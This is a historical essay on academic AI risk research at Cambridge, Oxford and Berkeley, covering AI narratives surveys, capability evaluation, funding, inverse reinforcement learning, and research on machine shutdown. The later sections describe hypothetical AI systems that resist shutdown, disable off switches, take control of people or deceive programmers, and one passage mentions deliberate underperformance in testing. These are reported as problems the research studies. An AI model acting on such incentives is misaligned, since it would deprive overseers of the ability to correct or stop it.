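CFI's project on AI narratives, which it began with the Royal Society, is the clearest case of humanities research at the Cambridge centres. Cave and the literary scholar Kanta Dihal surveyed about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019). They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will give them longer lives but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for freedom from work but fear becoming obsolete. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will then no longer need one another. They hope for power over enemies but fear that the machines will turn on them.

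For *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Cave, Kate Coughlan and Dihal then surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,078 people in the UK about these eight ideas. Asked what AI was, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% said it meant robots. Respondents were most familiar with ideas about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than people. Only two of the eight ideas, an easier life and a longer life, excited more people than they worried. Many respondents felt they had no influence over how AI developed.

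The survey shows a difficulty that AI risk researchers faced when speaking in public. The idea of machines overpowering humanity was already familiar, but in a form that many AI scientists associated with films. The survey does not show that films and novels caused people's fears about AI, since someone who had never seen a film about robots might still worry about their job.

### Measuring what machines can do

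José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Polytechnic University of Valencia long associated with CFI, led much of the most technical work. AI researchers usually compare systems by their scores on benchmarks, standard collections of test questions. A score shows how often a system got those questions right, but not which abilities it used or how it will do on different questions. Hernández-Orallo wanted to measure the abilities themselves, as psychologists try to do with people and animals. *Mapping Intelligence*, an early paper on the subject, had 16 authors. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists Price, Cave, Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh among them, alongside psychologists and engineers.

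Researchers at CFI and Imperial turned the idea into a competition in 2019, the Animal-AI Olympics. Entrants trained software agents to find food in a simulated arena, knowing what kinds of object it might contain but not what the tests would be. The organisers adapted the tests from experiments on animals. An agent might have to walk round a transparent barrier, or remember food that had rolled out of sight. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues later gave some of the tests to 52 children aged six to ten, in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022). Children and agents navigated about equally well in simple arenas. The children did much better when they had to take detours or keep track of hidden objects, and both groups did badly at using tools. The agents date from 2019, so the result is weak evidence about current AI, but the method separated abilities that a single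 total score would have hidden.

The group then moved to language models. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared older and newer models from three families on tasks such as addition and anagrams. The newer models gave more correct answers, but they also declined to answer much less often, so they gave wrong answers to many questions that older models would have avoided. They still made mistakes on some easy questions, so users could not identify a safe range of tasks. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones.

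A year later, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, again with Hernández-Orallo, offered a way to predict such failures. The researchers wrote 18 scales for the demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, running from 0 to 5 and above. A language model used the scales to rate some 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. The researchers plotted how often each of 15 models succeeded as a given demand rose, and defined a model's ability as the level at which it succeeded half the time. They could predict fairly well from a new question's ratings whether a particular model would answer it correctly, even when the question came from an unfamiliar benchmark. They also found that some benchmarks did not test what their names suggested; a supposed test of logic, for instance,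 might depend heavily on specialised knowledge.

A profile of a system's abilities matters for safety because people can avoid relying on the system where they expect it to fail. However, the profile doesn't reveal the system's goals. A model that deliberately answered badly during testing would get a low score for an ability it had, which is a version of Bostrom's warning about good behaviour under observation.

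Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh also helped to start two series of workshops on AI safety in 2019, one at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the other at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The workshops brought together people who worried about advanced AI and engineers who had to certify cars and industrial software. Workshop papers count for less in computer science than main-conference papers, but the workshops gave a humanities-led centre a regular place at large technical meetings. In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020), Hernández-Orallo, Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others reviewed the field's literature and found that safety researchers concentrated on a few kinds of AI system and did not do enough to anticipate others.

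### Why the work leaned towards policy and evaluation

CRASSH is one obvious explanation. As an arts and humanities host, it could not supply either centre with doctoral students in machine learning, and in 2023 CFI was still hoping to set up its own doctoral programme. When Cambridge gained an alignment research group with doctoral students in the 2020s, it was in the engineering department. But CRASSH cannot have set CSER's agenda, because the founders had chosen a broad list of dangers and begun to recruit advisers from policy and law months before they had a host.

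The founders' own interests fit the dates better. None of the three did research in machine learning. Price wanted CSER to produce guidance for managing extreme risks, and Rees wanted the public to take AI and synthetic biology as seriously as climate change. People with those aims will naturally write policy reports and hold workshops. CFI did have a senior machine learning researcher, Ghahramani, but he became chief scientist of Uber in 2017, within months of CFI's opening. Companies were hiring machine learning researchers everywhere, so a computer science department might have lost his time too.

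The funder's terms probably mattered less. Oxford Law Faculty's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round* gives the rules for the Trust's next round of centres, which may differ from those CFI accepted. At least 75% of a grant had to pay for research staff, including postgraduate students, and the rest had to cover everything else, including computing and travel. On £1 million a year that leaves at most £250,000, which CFI would have had to spread across four universities. This would rule out training large models, but alignment research in 2016 was mostly theory and small experiments. Russell's group at Berkeley, which had a share of the same grant, did technical work. Russell had other funders too, but the Trust plainly did not forbid such research.

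The measurement work suggests a narrower role for the host. Hernández-Orallo's main post was in Valencia and Shanahan's was at Imperial, so no humanities panel had to judge whether either deserved a permanent job. CFI could support technical research fairly easily when another institution employed the senior people. It was much harder for a centre in CRASSH to build its own technical group, with professors who would stay and teach students.

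### After the Leverhulme grant

CSER and CFI now share the Institute for Technology and Humanity with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which develops AI systems. The institute belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*. The centres' host is therefore still in the humanities, but its discipline now indicates even less about the work they do. Anna Korhonen, who directs the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, works in the faculty of modern languages and linguistics but is a professor of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.

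Korhonen and Cave now direct the institute together. Cave is also CFI's academic director, and Rachel Adams, the founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance, is its executive director, according to Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*. CSER has had more trouble keeping a leader. The historian Matthew Connelly became director in July 2023, in a five-year post that CSER needed outside help to fund, according to Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*. The political scientist Sonja Amadae took over in March 2025.

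In May 2026, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page listed 53 people across the three centres, including support staff. The institute classed 27 of them as academic staff, at least 16 of whom worked at CFI. These figures are rough because the academic list left out some research fellows.

Counted from CFI's opening, the ten years of Leverhulme funding would have run out in October 2026. Under its 2018 rules, the Trust would not normally award a follow-on grant, and any centre wishing to continue would have to do so on its own initiative or its university's. Cambridge seems to be relying partly on teaching. By late 2023 CFI's master's course in AI ethics and society was entering its fourth year, and CFI had just launched a second degree on the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. The institute has since hired six academics to teach and do research, two for each centre. Their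 subjects range from trustworthy AI to infectious disease. At most one of them, Alexandru Marcoci, who studies how AI affects democratic institutions, is a philosopher of the kind who founded CSER.

The network around CFI has shrunk. FHI closed in 2024, and *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, from the University of Cambridge, now lists only Imperial and Berkeley as partners.

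## 2013–2016: Why Berkeley's computer scientists took up the problem

Before any of the four centres existed, Stuart Russell was asking what would happen if AI succeeded. The first edition of his textbook, from 1994, had a section called "What if we do succeed?". He told Quanta Magazine in *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) that he wrote it because people in AI did not seem to be thinking about the question much. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture", which left him with the impression that most of the field was not interested in the long-term effects of major advances. GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose staff were then setting up Open Philanthropy, recorded this in *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). FHI opened in 2005, so its philosophers cannot have given Russell the idea. However, he had no research programme on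 the question, and it stayed a side interest for about twenty years.

### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

In reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a numerical reward, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the opposite problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches some behaviour and tries to work out what reward it is meant to maximise. Researchers originally studied this problem to recover the rewards that drive people and animals, which nobody can see directly, and to let machines learn skills by watching experts, aims that had little to do with catastrophe.

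Suppose a commuter can get to work in 10 minutes by road or 15 minutes through a park. The observer assumes that the commuter loses *a* points for each minute of travel and gains *b* points for going through the park. One morning the commuter chooses the park. If that was the better choice, then *b* − 15*a* is at least −10*a*, so *b* is at least 5*a*, and the park is worth at least five minutes of the commuter's time. The next morning a locked gate lengthens the park route to 25 minutes, and the commuter takes the road. If that was also the better choice, then −10*a* is at least *b* − 25*a*, so *b* is at most 15*a*. From these two choices alone, the observer can infer that the park is worth between 5 and 15 minutes to the commuter.

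Real problems involve long sequences of choices with uncertain results. Researchers usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the rewards. A policy specifies an action for every situation. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. The inverse problem is to take a policy, or a record of someone following it, and find a reward that would make that policy the best one.

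Andrew Ng and Russell worked out the mathematics in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They described the full set of rewards that would make a given policy optimal, and gave three algorithms for choosing one. The set is always too large to identify the person's actual reward. In the commuter's case, *a* = 0 and *b* = 0 satisfy both inequalities, because a person who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer either route. Ng and Russell therefore favoured rewards under which the observed behaviour does clearly better than the alternatives. This is a sensible rule for getting an answer, but it is an assumption about the person that the observer has no evidence for.

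Pieter Abbeel, later a professor at Berkeley, took up the method while he was at Stanford with Ng. Their example was driving, where it is hard to write down how a driver should trade speed against other things. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights like *a* and *b* for minutes and parks. If a learner's trips take as long as the commuter's on average, and go through the park as often, the learner scores exactly as well as the commuter whatever *a* and *b* are. It can therefore match the expert without discovering the weights. That is good enough for a car on an ordinary road, but a machine that could do things no person had ever done would have no behaviour to match, so it would need to know the goal itself.

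Anca Dragan, a new assistant professor at Berkeley, came to the subject from robotics. She studied how robots and people interpret one another, for example how a robot arm can move so that someone watching quickly sees what it is reaching for. A robot working beside people constantly has to guess their aims from their movements, whether or not anyone is worried about superintelligence.

In 2015, Russell gave the example of a household robot that watches its owner get up, grind some brown beans in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then look happy. The robot should learn that people value coffee in the morning without learning to want coffee for itself. Russell's group handled this difficulty with the assistance game, a model in which the machine helps a person whose goals it does not fully know.

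With these methods, computer scientists could work on a version of the question "what do people want?" They could give a simulated person a known reward, run an algorithm on that person's behaviour, and measure how much of the reward it recovered. They could also prove theorems about how much behaviour the algorithm needed. Their colleagues already knew how to judge such results. The question was also fairly neglected. In slides for a talk called *AI: The Story So Far*, Russell pointed out that AI, economics, statistics, operations research and control theory all take the objective as given, so none of them dealt much with where a machine's objective should come from.

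An algorithm that assumes people choose well will treat a smoker's habit as a considered preference, and one that learns from a reckless driver will learn to be reckless. Solving the technical problem of inferring what people value from what they do would also leave open the philosophical questions of what they ought to value and whose values should count when they disagree. Russell acknowledged some of this in Quanta Magazine, where he said that human values might always remain somewhat mysterious. He hoped to prove that a machine which had "got the basics right" could not be very harmful, but nobody had such a proof in 2015.

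### Beijing, Oxford and Puerto Rico

In August 2013 Russell chaired a panel on the future of AI in Beijing at IJCAI, one of the field's main conferences. He invited Anders Sandberg of FHI, a former president of AAAI, and Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car. Bryson (2013), who was also on the panel, describes it in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*. The speakers expected a small audience because it was a Friday afternoon and the last research talks were over, but they filled the hall. They argued about whether humanity ever faces threats to its existence, and Thrun was extremely optimistic. The full hall shows that AI researchers were curious about the subject, though attending a debate takes little effort.

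The next month Russell went to Oxford for the conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that FHI hosted at St Antony's College. He gave the opening keynote, on "Rationality and Intelligence", according to PT-AI's *Programme* (2013). The title suggests a talk about his long-standing interest in what counts as rational for a machine that cannot compute everything, rather than about catastrophe. On the second day Vincent Müller presented a poll that he and Bostrom had conducted of experts on future progress in AI. The conference brought Russell together with the Oxford group, but it is unlikely to have first persuaded him to take AI risk seriously, because he had already organised the Beijing panel.

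Müller later edited a book of papers from the conference, and wrote in its introduction, *New developments in the philosophy of AI* (Müller, 2016), that the long-term risks of AI "now appear to be a worthy concern". He was writing for philosophers, whereas Russell had to persuade computer scientists. In February 2014, Russell told GiveWell that this was difficult because many of them associated the subject with science fiction and with a fringe that usually lacked technical credentials. Some took talk of risk as an attack on their field. Most had more immediate problems to work on, and distant ones would take time away from that work.

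He thought the main obstacle, though, was that researchers had no technical framework. He suggested sending about a dozen of them on a retreat for a week or two, and expected them to need a few years after that to publish a framework and get some useful results. He thought government science agencies would probably pay for the work only after that. GiveWell's notes don't record him proposing inverse reinforcement learning as the framework. He warned that teaching a machine through rewards would not avoid Bostrom's paperclip problem, because someone still has to decide what earns the reward.

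Russell was on sabbatical in Paris at about this time. The magazine article *AI and Uncertainty* describes him riding the Metro to a choir rehearsal one winter evening in 2014, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it struck him that AI should support such human moments rather than simply pursue an objective someone had given it. Stories about sudden insights tend to get neater with time, but by March 2015 he was presenting inverse reinforcement learning as one way for a machine to acquire human values, a problem he said he was working on.

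By then the Future of Life Institute had held something like the retreat he wanted, though it was larger and shorter. It brought 79 people to Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015, with no journalists present and a rule against repeating what anyone said without permission. Jaan Tallinn, who had co-founded both CSER and the institute, paid for the meeting. The biographies in the institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) list 75 people, including DeepMind's three founders, the presidents of AAAI and IJCAI, and at least five of FHI's staff. The Berkeley participants were Russell and two doctoral students in computer science, Nicholas Hay and Paul Christiano. Abbeel and Dragan are not listed, and Bart Selman of Cornell is the only one listed of the seven collaborators CHAI named the following year, so the meeting probably did not recruit the Berkeley team directly.

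Russell drafted an open letter for the occasion and signed it first. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and included the sentence "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 8,600 people had signed by the end of the year, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The wording probably helped, since nearly everyone who builds a system already wants it to do what they intend. Signing did not commit researchers to accepting Bostrom's conclusions or changing their research topic.

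A longer document on research priorities accompanied the letter. Russell (computer science, Berkeley), Dewey (FHI) and Tegmark (physics, MIT) wrote the journal version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). So Dewey, a technical researcher employed in Oxford's philosophy faculty, helped to write the agenda that computer scientists applied for money to carry out.

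### Who received the first grants

Elon Musk gave $10 million for research after the Puerto Rico meeting. About 300 research groups applied for a total of about $105 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* explains that Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover. On 1 July 2015 the institute announced 37 awards worth about $7 million: 32 for research projects, one for a centre, and four for conferences and education.

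Of the 32 project grants, 25 went to people at universities, and about 20 of those people worked in computer science or engineering. The count by discipline is rough because the list of awards gives universities but not departments. The grants were the first large sum for AI safety open to ordinary technical faculty, who clearly wanted the money. It is less clear how many changed their research, since some of the titles, such as "Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems", could describe work that was already under way.

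At the three universities compared here, the awards were as follows.

| University | Recipient | Home | Project | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Stuart Russell | Computer science | Value alignment and moral metareasoning | $342,727 |
| Berkeley | Paul Christiano | Computer science (doctoral student) | Counterfactual human oversight | $50,000 |
| Oxford | Nick Bostrom | FHI, philosophy | Strategic research centre for AI | $1,500,000 |
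| Oxford | Owain Evans | FHI, philosophy | Inferring human values | $227,212 |
| Oxford | Michael Wooldridge | Computer science | A code of ethics for AI research | $125,000 |
| Cambridge | Adrian Weller | Engineering | Self-policing AI agents | $50,000 |
| Cambridge | Ramana Kumar | Computer science | Formal verification of reflective reasoning | $36,750 |

Russell received the largest of the 32 project grants, but Bostrom's centre, which FHI shared with CSER, received more than four times as much. The money would make FHI the world's largest institute working on responses to smarter-than-human AI, according to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). A philosophy faculty was therefore still the main academic home of AI risk research in mid-2015.

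Evans's project fits a simple division between the disciplines least well. It was titled "Inferring Human Values: Learning 'Ought', not 'Is'" and addressed nearly the same question as Russell's work. As a doctoral student in MIT's department of linguistics and philosophy, Evans had also worked with a computing group there. An institution based in philosophy could evidently host technical research on values if it found someone trained in both fields.

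### The grant that opened CHAI

Open Philanthropy had discussed supporting Russell with him several times before 2016. That year it made AI risk a major priority, and the two sides began to plan a centre. Open Philanthropy then recommended $5,555,550 over five years, and CHAI opened in August. The grant page names seven co-investigators and collaborators:

- Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, computer scientists at Berkeley
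- Tom Griffiths, a psychologist and cognitive scientist at Berkeley
- Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern, computer scientists at Cornell
- Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja, computer scientists at the University of Michigan

Inverse reinforcement learning needs an account of how people fall short of choosing well, and Griffiths's field bears directly on that weakness. The proposed topics included human inconsistency, the limits on how much people can compute, the properties of ideal value systems, and trade-offs between people. Moral philosophers have long argued about the last two, but none of the seven was a philosopher.

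Open Philanthropy gave two sets of reasons, one about Russell and one about the university. Russell seemed to it more focused on the risks it cared about than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority it knew of, and he had a good reputation across the field. Open Philanthropy was also studying how new academic fields had begun, and had the impression that successful philanthropists had very often paid for new centres. It hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make AI safety part of machine learning, let existing researchers spend more time on it, and lead others to consider it as a career. FHI was also at a major university, but machine learning researchers did not regard its director as one of their own.

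Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not have announced such a centre without substantial new money. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American military's research agency, DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years through Cambridge's CFI, but most of it was already committed. He estimated that a fully funded centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and would later need about $7 million a year. The grant came to roughly $1.1 million a year, well below even his first-year estimate. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy considered that competition too uncertain and too slow to wait for.

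Money therefore helps to explain why CHAI opened in 2016 and not earlier. It explains much less about why the centre did technical work, because Open Philanthropy chose Russell partly for his existing interests and reputation.

Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that, after two years, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would consider its reputation reasonably good. It is uncertain whether both conditions were met. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2021 with $11,955,246 over five years, about $2.4 million a year, to expand CHAI's research and student training. The doubled support suggests that Open Philanthropy thought well of CHAI, but it is little evidence of what CHAI was spending in August 2018, when the forecast fell due.

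### Technical departments at Oxford and Cambridge

Several engineers and computer scientists at the two British universities were interested in AI risk in these years. Michael Osborne, an associate professor who helped lead a machine learning group in Oxford's engineering department, went to Puerto Rico. So did Adrian Weller, then a researcher in a machine learning laboratory at Cambridge. In 2015 Russell gave a public lecture in Cambridge, hosted by CSER, on how to keep future AI beneficial. He noted in the abstract that some in the mainstream AI community dismissed the risk (reproduced in Krakovna (2015), *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*). He did not name anyone at Oxford or Cambridge, and a lack of grants or conference invitations is not evidence that a department's staff were sceptical. Most may have been busy with other research.

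Osborne's case is the most instructive because he had a lasting post in a technical department, which FHI's fellows lacked, and he knew the Oxford group well. But his best-known work with them was on employment. Through the programme on future technology that Bostrom directed, Osborne and Carl Frey developed a way to estimate which jobs machines could take over, and claimed that 47% of jobs might be at risk. Sandberg calls the claim widely cited and misunderstood. Wooldridge, Oxford's other technical recipient, had money for a code of ethics, which concerns researchers' conduct more than machines' goals. Weller was too early in his academic career to set up a centre.

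Companies were also competing for these people. In October 2014 Google's DeepMind hired the seven founders of two Oxford start-ups, three of whom were professors who kept part-time posts at the university. Ghahramani moved to Uber in 2017. But American departments were losing people to industry too, so this cannot be the main reason for the difference.

Stanford is a useful check on the other explanations because it had the method, a strong computer science department and some of the money, but opened no counterpart to CHAI in 2016. Abbeel and Ng had developed their version of inverse reinforcement learning there, and Stanford researchers won four of the institute's 32 project grants, more than those at any other university. Berkeley also had Russell, who had been raising the question since 1994 and was senior enough to build a centre around it. Even at Berkeley, the founding grant named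 only three members of the computer science faculty.

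## 2010–2017: The switch-off problem in philosophy and in computer science

If Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is right, machines with many different goals may have a motive to stop people from switching them off. Between 2010 and 2017, researchers in Oxford's philosophy faculty and Berkeley's computer science department both tried to work out how to build a machine without that motive. Few other questions received serious attention at both universities, so their papers on this one allow an unusually direct comparison of the two.

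### Compensating a machine for shutdown

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. Someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first hint of betrayal. A very capable AI could simply take control of the explosives, or of the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, so that taking control of them would be wasted effort. Nobody would need to understand the AI's other goals, or even define betrayal.

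The scheme assumes that the AI has a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, and that it chooses the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. Suppose finishing a job is worth 10 to a machine, shutting down is worth 1, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press its off button. If the machine leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 5.5. Disabling the button takes some effort, which reduces the value of the finished job to 9, but this is still higher than 5.5, so the machine disables the button.

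Armstrong's correction subtracts the 1 that the machine expects from shutdown and adds the 10 it would expect from carrying on, which gives it a bonus of 9 for shutting down. Both outcomes are now worth 10, so the machine expects 10 however likely a press is. Disabling the button would leave it with 9, so it no longer has any reason to do that. Armstrong proved the general version, in which the machine's decisions before the event do not depend on the event's probability.

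However, the bonus gives the machine no reason to keep the button working. If a wire to the button came loose, the machine would expect 10 whether or not it repaired the wire, so it would spend no time on the repair. And if it could use the wire to improve the finished job to 10.1, it would pull the wire out.

Armstrong worried that leaving the AI to calculate the corrections might be dangerous, though it would be much better at this than people. He expected that an AI would keep the correction in most circumstances when it redesigned itself, but he could not guarantee it. The AI might also keep the correction but undermine its purpose in some other way.

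### What a correctable machine would have to do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set a broader standard. Three of the four authors, including Yudkowsky, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the new name of the Singularity Institute. Armstrong was the fourth. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though a goal-directed system would by default have reasons to resist. They require such a system to do at least the following:

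- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- avoid manipulating or deceiving them
- repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds new systems or rewrites itself

Soares and colleagues thought that the obvious approach, penalising deception and any interference with the button, would fail because the machine would still benefit from misleading its programmers and would look for methods the penalty did not cover. They compared it to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted a machine with no motive to deceive or interfere, so that there would be nothing to obstruct.

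They then took shutdown as a small test case, in which a machine acts, its programmers may press a button, and the machine acts again. The machine should shut down if they press the button, and it should have no motive to prevent or cause a press. Any machines it builds should obey shutdown commands too. Otherwise, the machine should pursue its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down cannot reliably meet these conditions. If the reward is too low, the machine will try to prevent a press. If it is too high, the machine will try to get the button pressed, and a machine that cannot reach the button might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press it. Soares and colleagues therefore tried a version of Armstrong's compensation, which adjusts to whatever the machine has just done. With this version, the machine shuts down on command and has no incentive to change the chance of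 a press.

It still fails in two ways. Suppose the machine is writing software for cranes on a building site. Making the cranes obey the shutdown command takes a little time and reduces the value of the finished building from 10 to 9.9. If the machine skips this step, a shutdown would leave the cranes swinging, which is worth −1,000. But the compensation would then rise to 1,010, bringing the machine's total back to 10. The machine therefore prefers to skip the step, however bad the consequences of a shutdown would be.

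The other failure involves luck. Suppose a coin toss will give the machine 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, when the machine gets 10, and the compensation makes a press worth 10 too. The machine now expects 10 whichever way the coin lands, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues noticed that this resembled evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. The philosopher David Lewis had criticised that theory for promoting "an irrational policy of managing the news".

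They thought that a different treatment of hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. The crane problem looked harder, because it comes from the balancing that makes the machine indifferent. They wrote that a version Armstrong was about to publish in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) avoids the crane problem, but makes the machine act on false beliefs and accept bad bets. No one had properly defined shutdown either. A machine halfway through putting up a building might endanger people by stopping at once, or might need several days to make the site safe. The paper describes the problem as "wide-open".

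### Interruptions that a robot does not learn from

Armstrong wrote his next paper on the subject, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind. It is about machines that learn by trial and error, and it gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. A trip outside therefore brings 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, though its owner wanted the boxes brought in. A robot that learned from its interruptions in this way might also learn to disable its off button.

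Orseau and Armstrong's remedy was to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's own choices, rather than as an event in its surroundings. They call a robot safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

Some common learning methods already work this way. Q-learning, for instance, keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation. It updates each estimate as if the robot will take the best available action next, even if an operator forced it to do something else. A related method called Sarsa uses the action the robot really took, so forced stops lower its estimates of the actions that led to them. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this with a small change to Sarsa's calculation, replacing the forced action with one the robot would have chosen itself.

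They also proved that an idealised agent, too demanding for any real computer, could have the same property while learning to do well in a very wide range of environments. They offered this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown, and it does show that an intelligent agent need not resist. However, their guarantee covers only what the robot does in the long run, and it requires the override to fail some of the time at first so that the robot can explore. They also assumed that the designers had given the robot the right reward, but the main reason for wanting an off switch is that the reward may be wrong. In addition, a robot that expects no more interruptions has no reason to keep the button working.

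In *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, Pickles quotes Orseau describing the collaboration as "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research".

### A game in which only the human knows the goal

At Berkeley, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell began from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goal from their behaviour. The method assumes that the person acts alone while the machine watches. But a good teacher would explain the steps of making coffee, show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it try, rather than just make the coffee as efficiently as possible.

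Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game between a human and a robot. The game has a set of possible situations, actions for each player, probabilities for how those actions lead to new situations, and a set of possible goals. At the start, one goal is picked at random, and only the human sees which. Both players know how likely each goal was, and both can see what the other does. They receive the same reward, which depends on the human's goal. The robot therefore has a reason to learn the goal and the human has a reason to teach it, though neither behaviour is programmed in.

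The paper's main finding is that an expert's best performance may not be the best way to teach a robot. In its example, the human makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Someone working alone would do best to make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that expects expert behaviour will conclude that the human probably has a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the human loses 0.02, but the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

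In simulations, the researchers gave a robot demonstrations of how to move around a grid on which some areas were worth more than others. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. An instructive demonstrator visited other good areas as well. Across 500 randomly chosen goals, the robot did better after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones. The demonstrator was a computer program, so the simulations tested the mathematics but didn't show how real people teach.

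Working out the best strategies also took a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor, which let them solve larger problems and drop the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

Researchers now usually call these models assistance games, partly because "cooperative" has another meaning in game theory, as *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* explains. Alan Fern and colleagues had already modelled an assistant that does not know its user's goal, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) credits them with introducing assistance games. But they treated the user as part of the assistant's environment, so the user in their model had no reason to teach the assistant.

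### The off-switch game

The same four Berkeley researchers then applied this approach to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which gives the robot three options. It can act without letting anyone stop it, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot is trying to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

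Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, and the human always judges correctly, the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the robot can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6. Leaving the switch alone and waiting is therefore worth 4 more than acting at once.

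The switch helps this robot achieve its own aim, because the robot learns from a press that the action would have been bad. If the switch were instead like lightning, which strikes at random, waiting would be pointless. With a 50% chance of a strike, waiting would be worth 1 and acting at once 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the results in *Corrigibility*, where the machine learned nothing from the press about the value of its goal and the best anyone could achieve was indifference.

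But people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, they will sometimes block the good action or allow the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*. This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. If *e* is higher, the robot does better by ignoring the switch.

The more confident the robot is, the less error it will tolerate:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Robot prefers to wait if *e* is |
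|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | below 0.4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10*e* | below 0.1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | below 0.01 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | never |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, the robot defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If the robot is 100% confident, acting and waiting are equally good when the human is a perfect judge, and the robot prefers to act if there is any chance of human error. A robot that is certain about the goal therefore has no incentive to defer.

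A robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not stop because the child presses a big red button. Designers also can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful.

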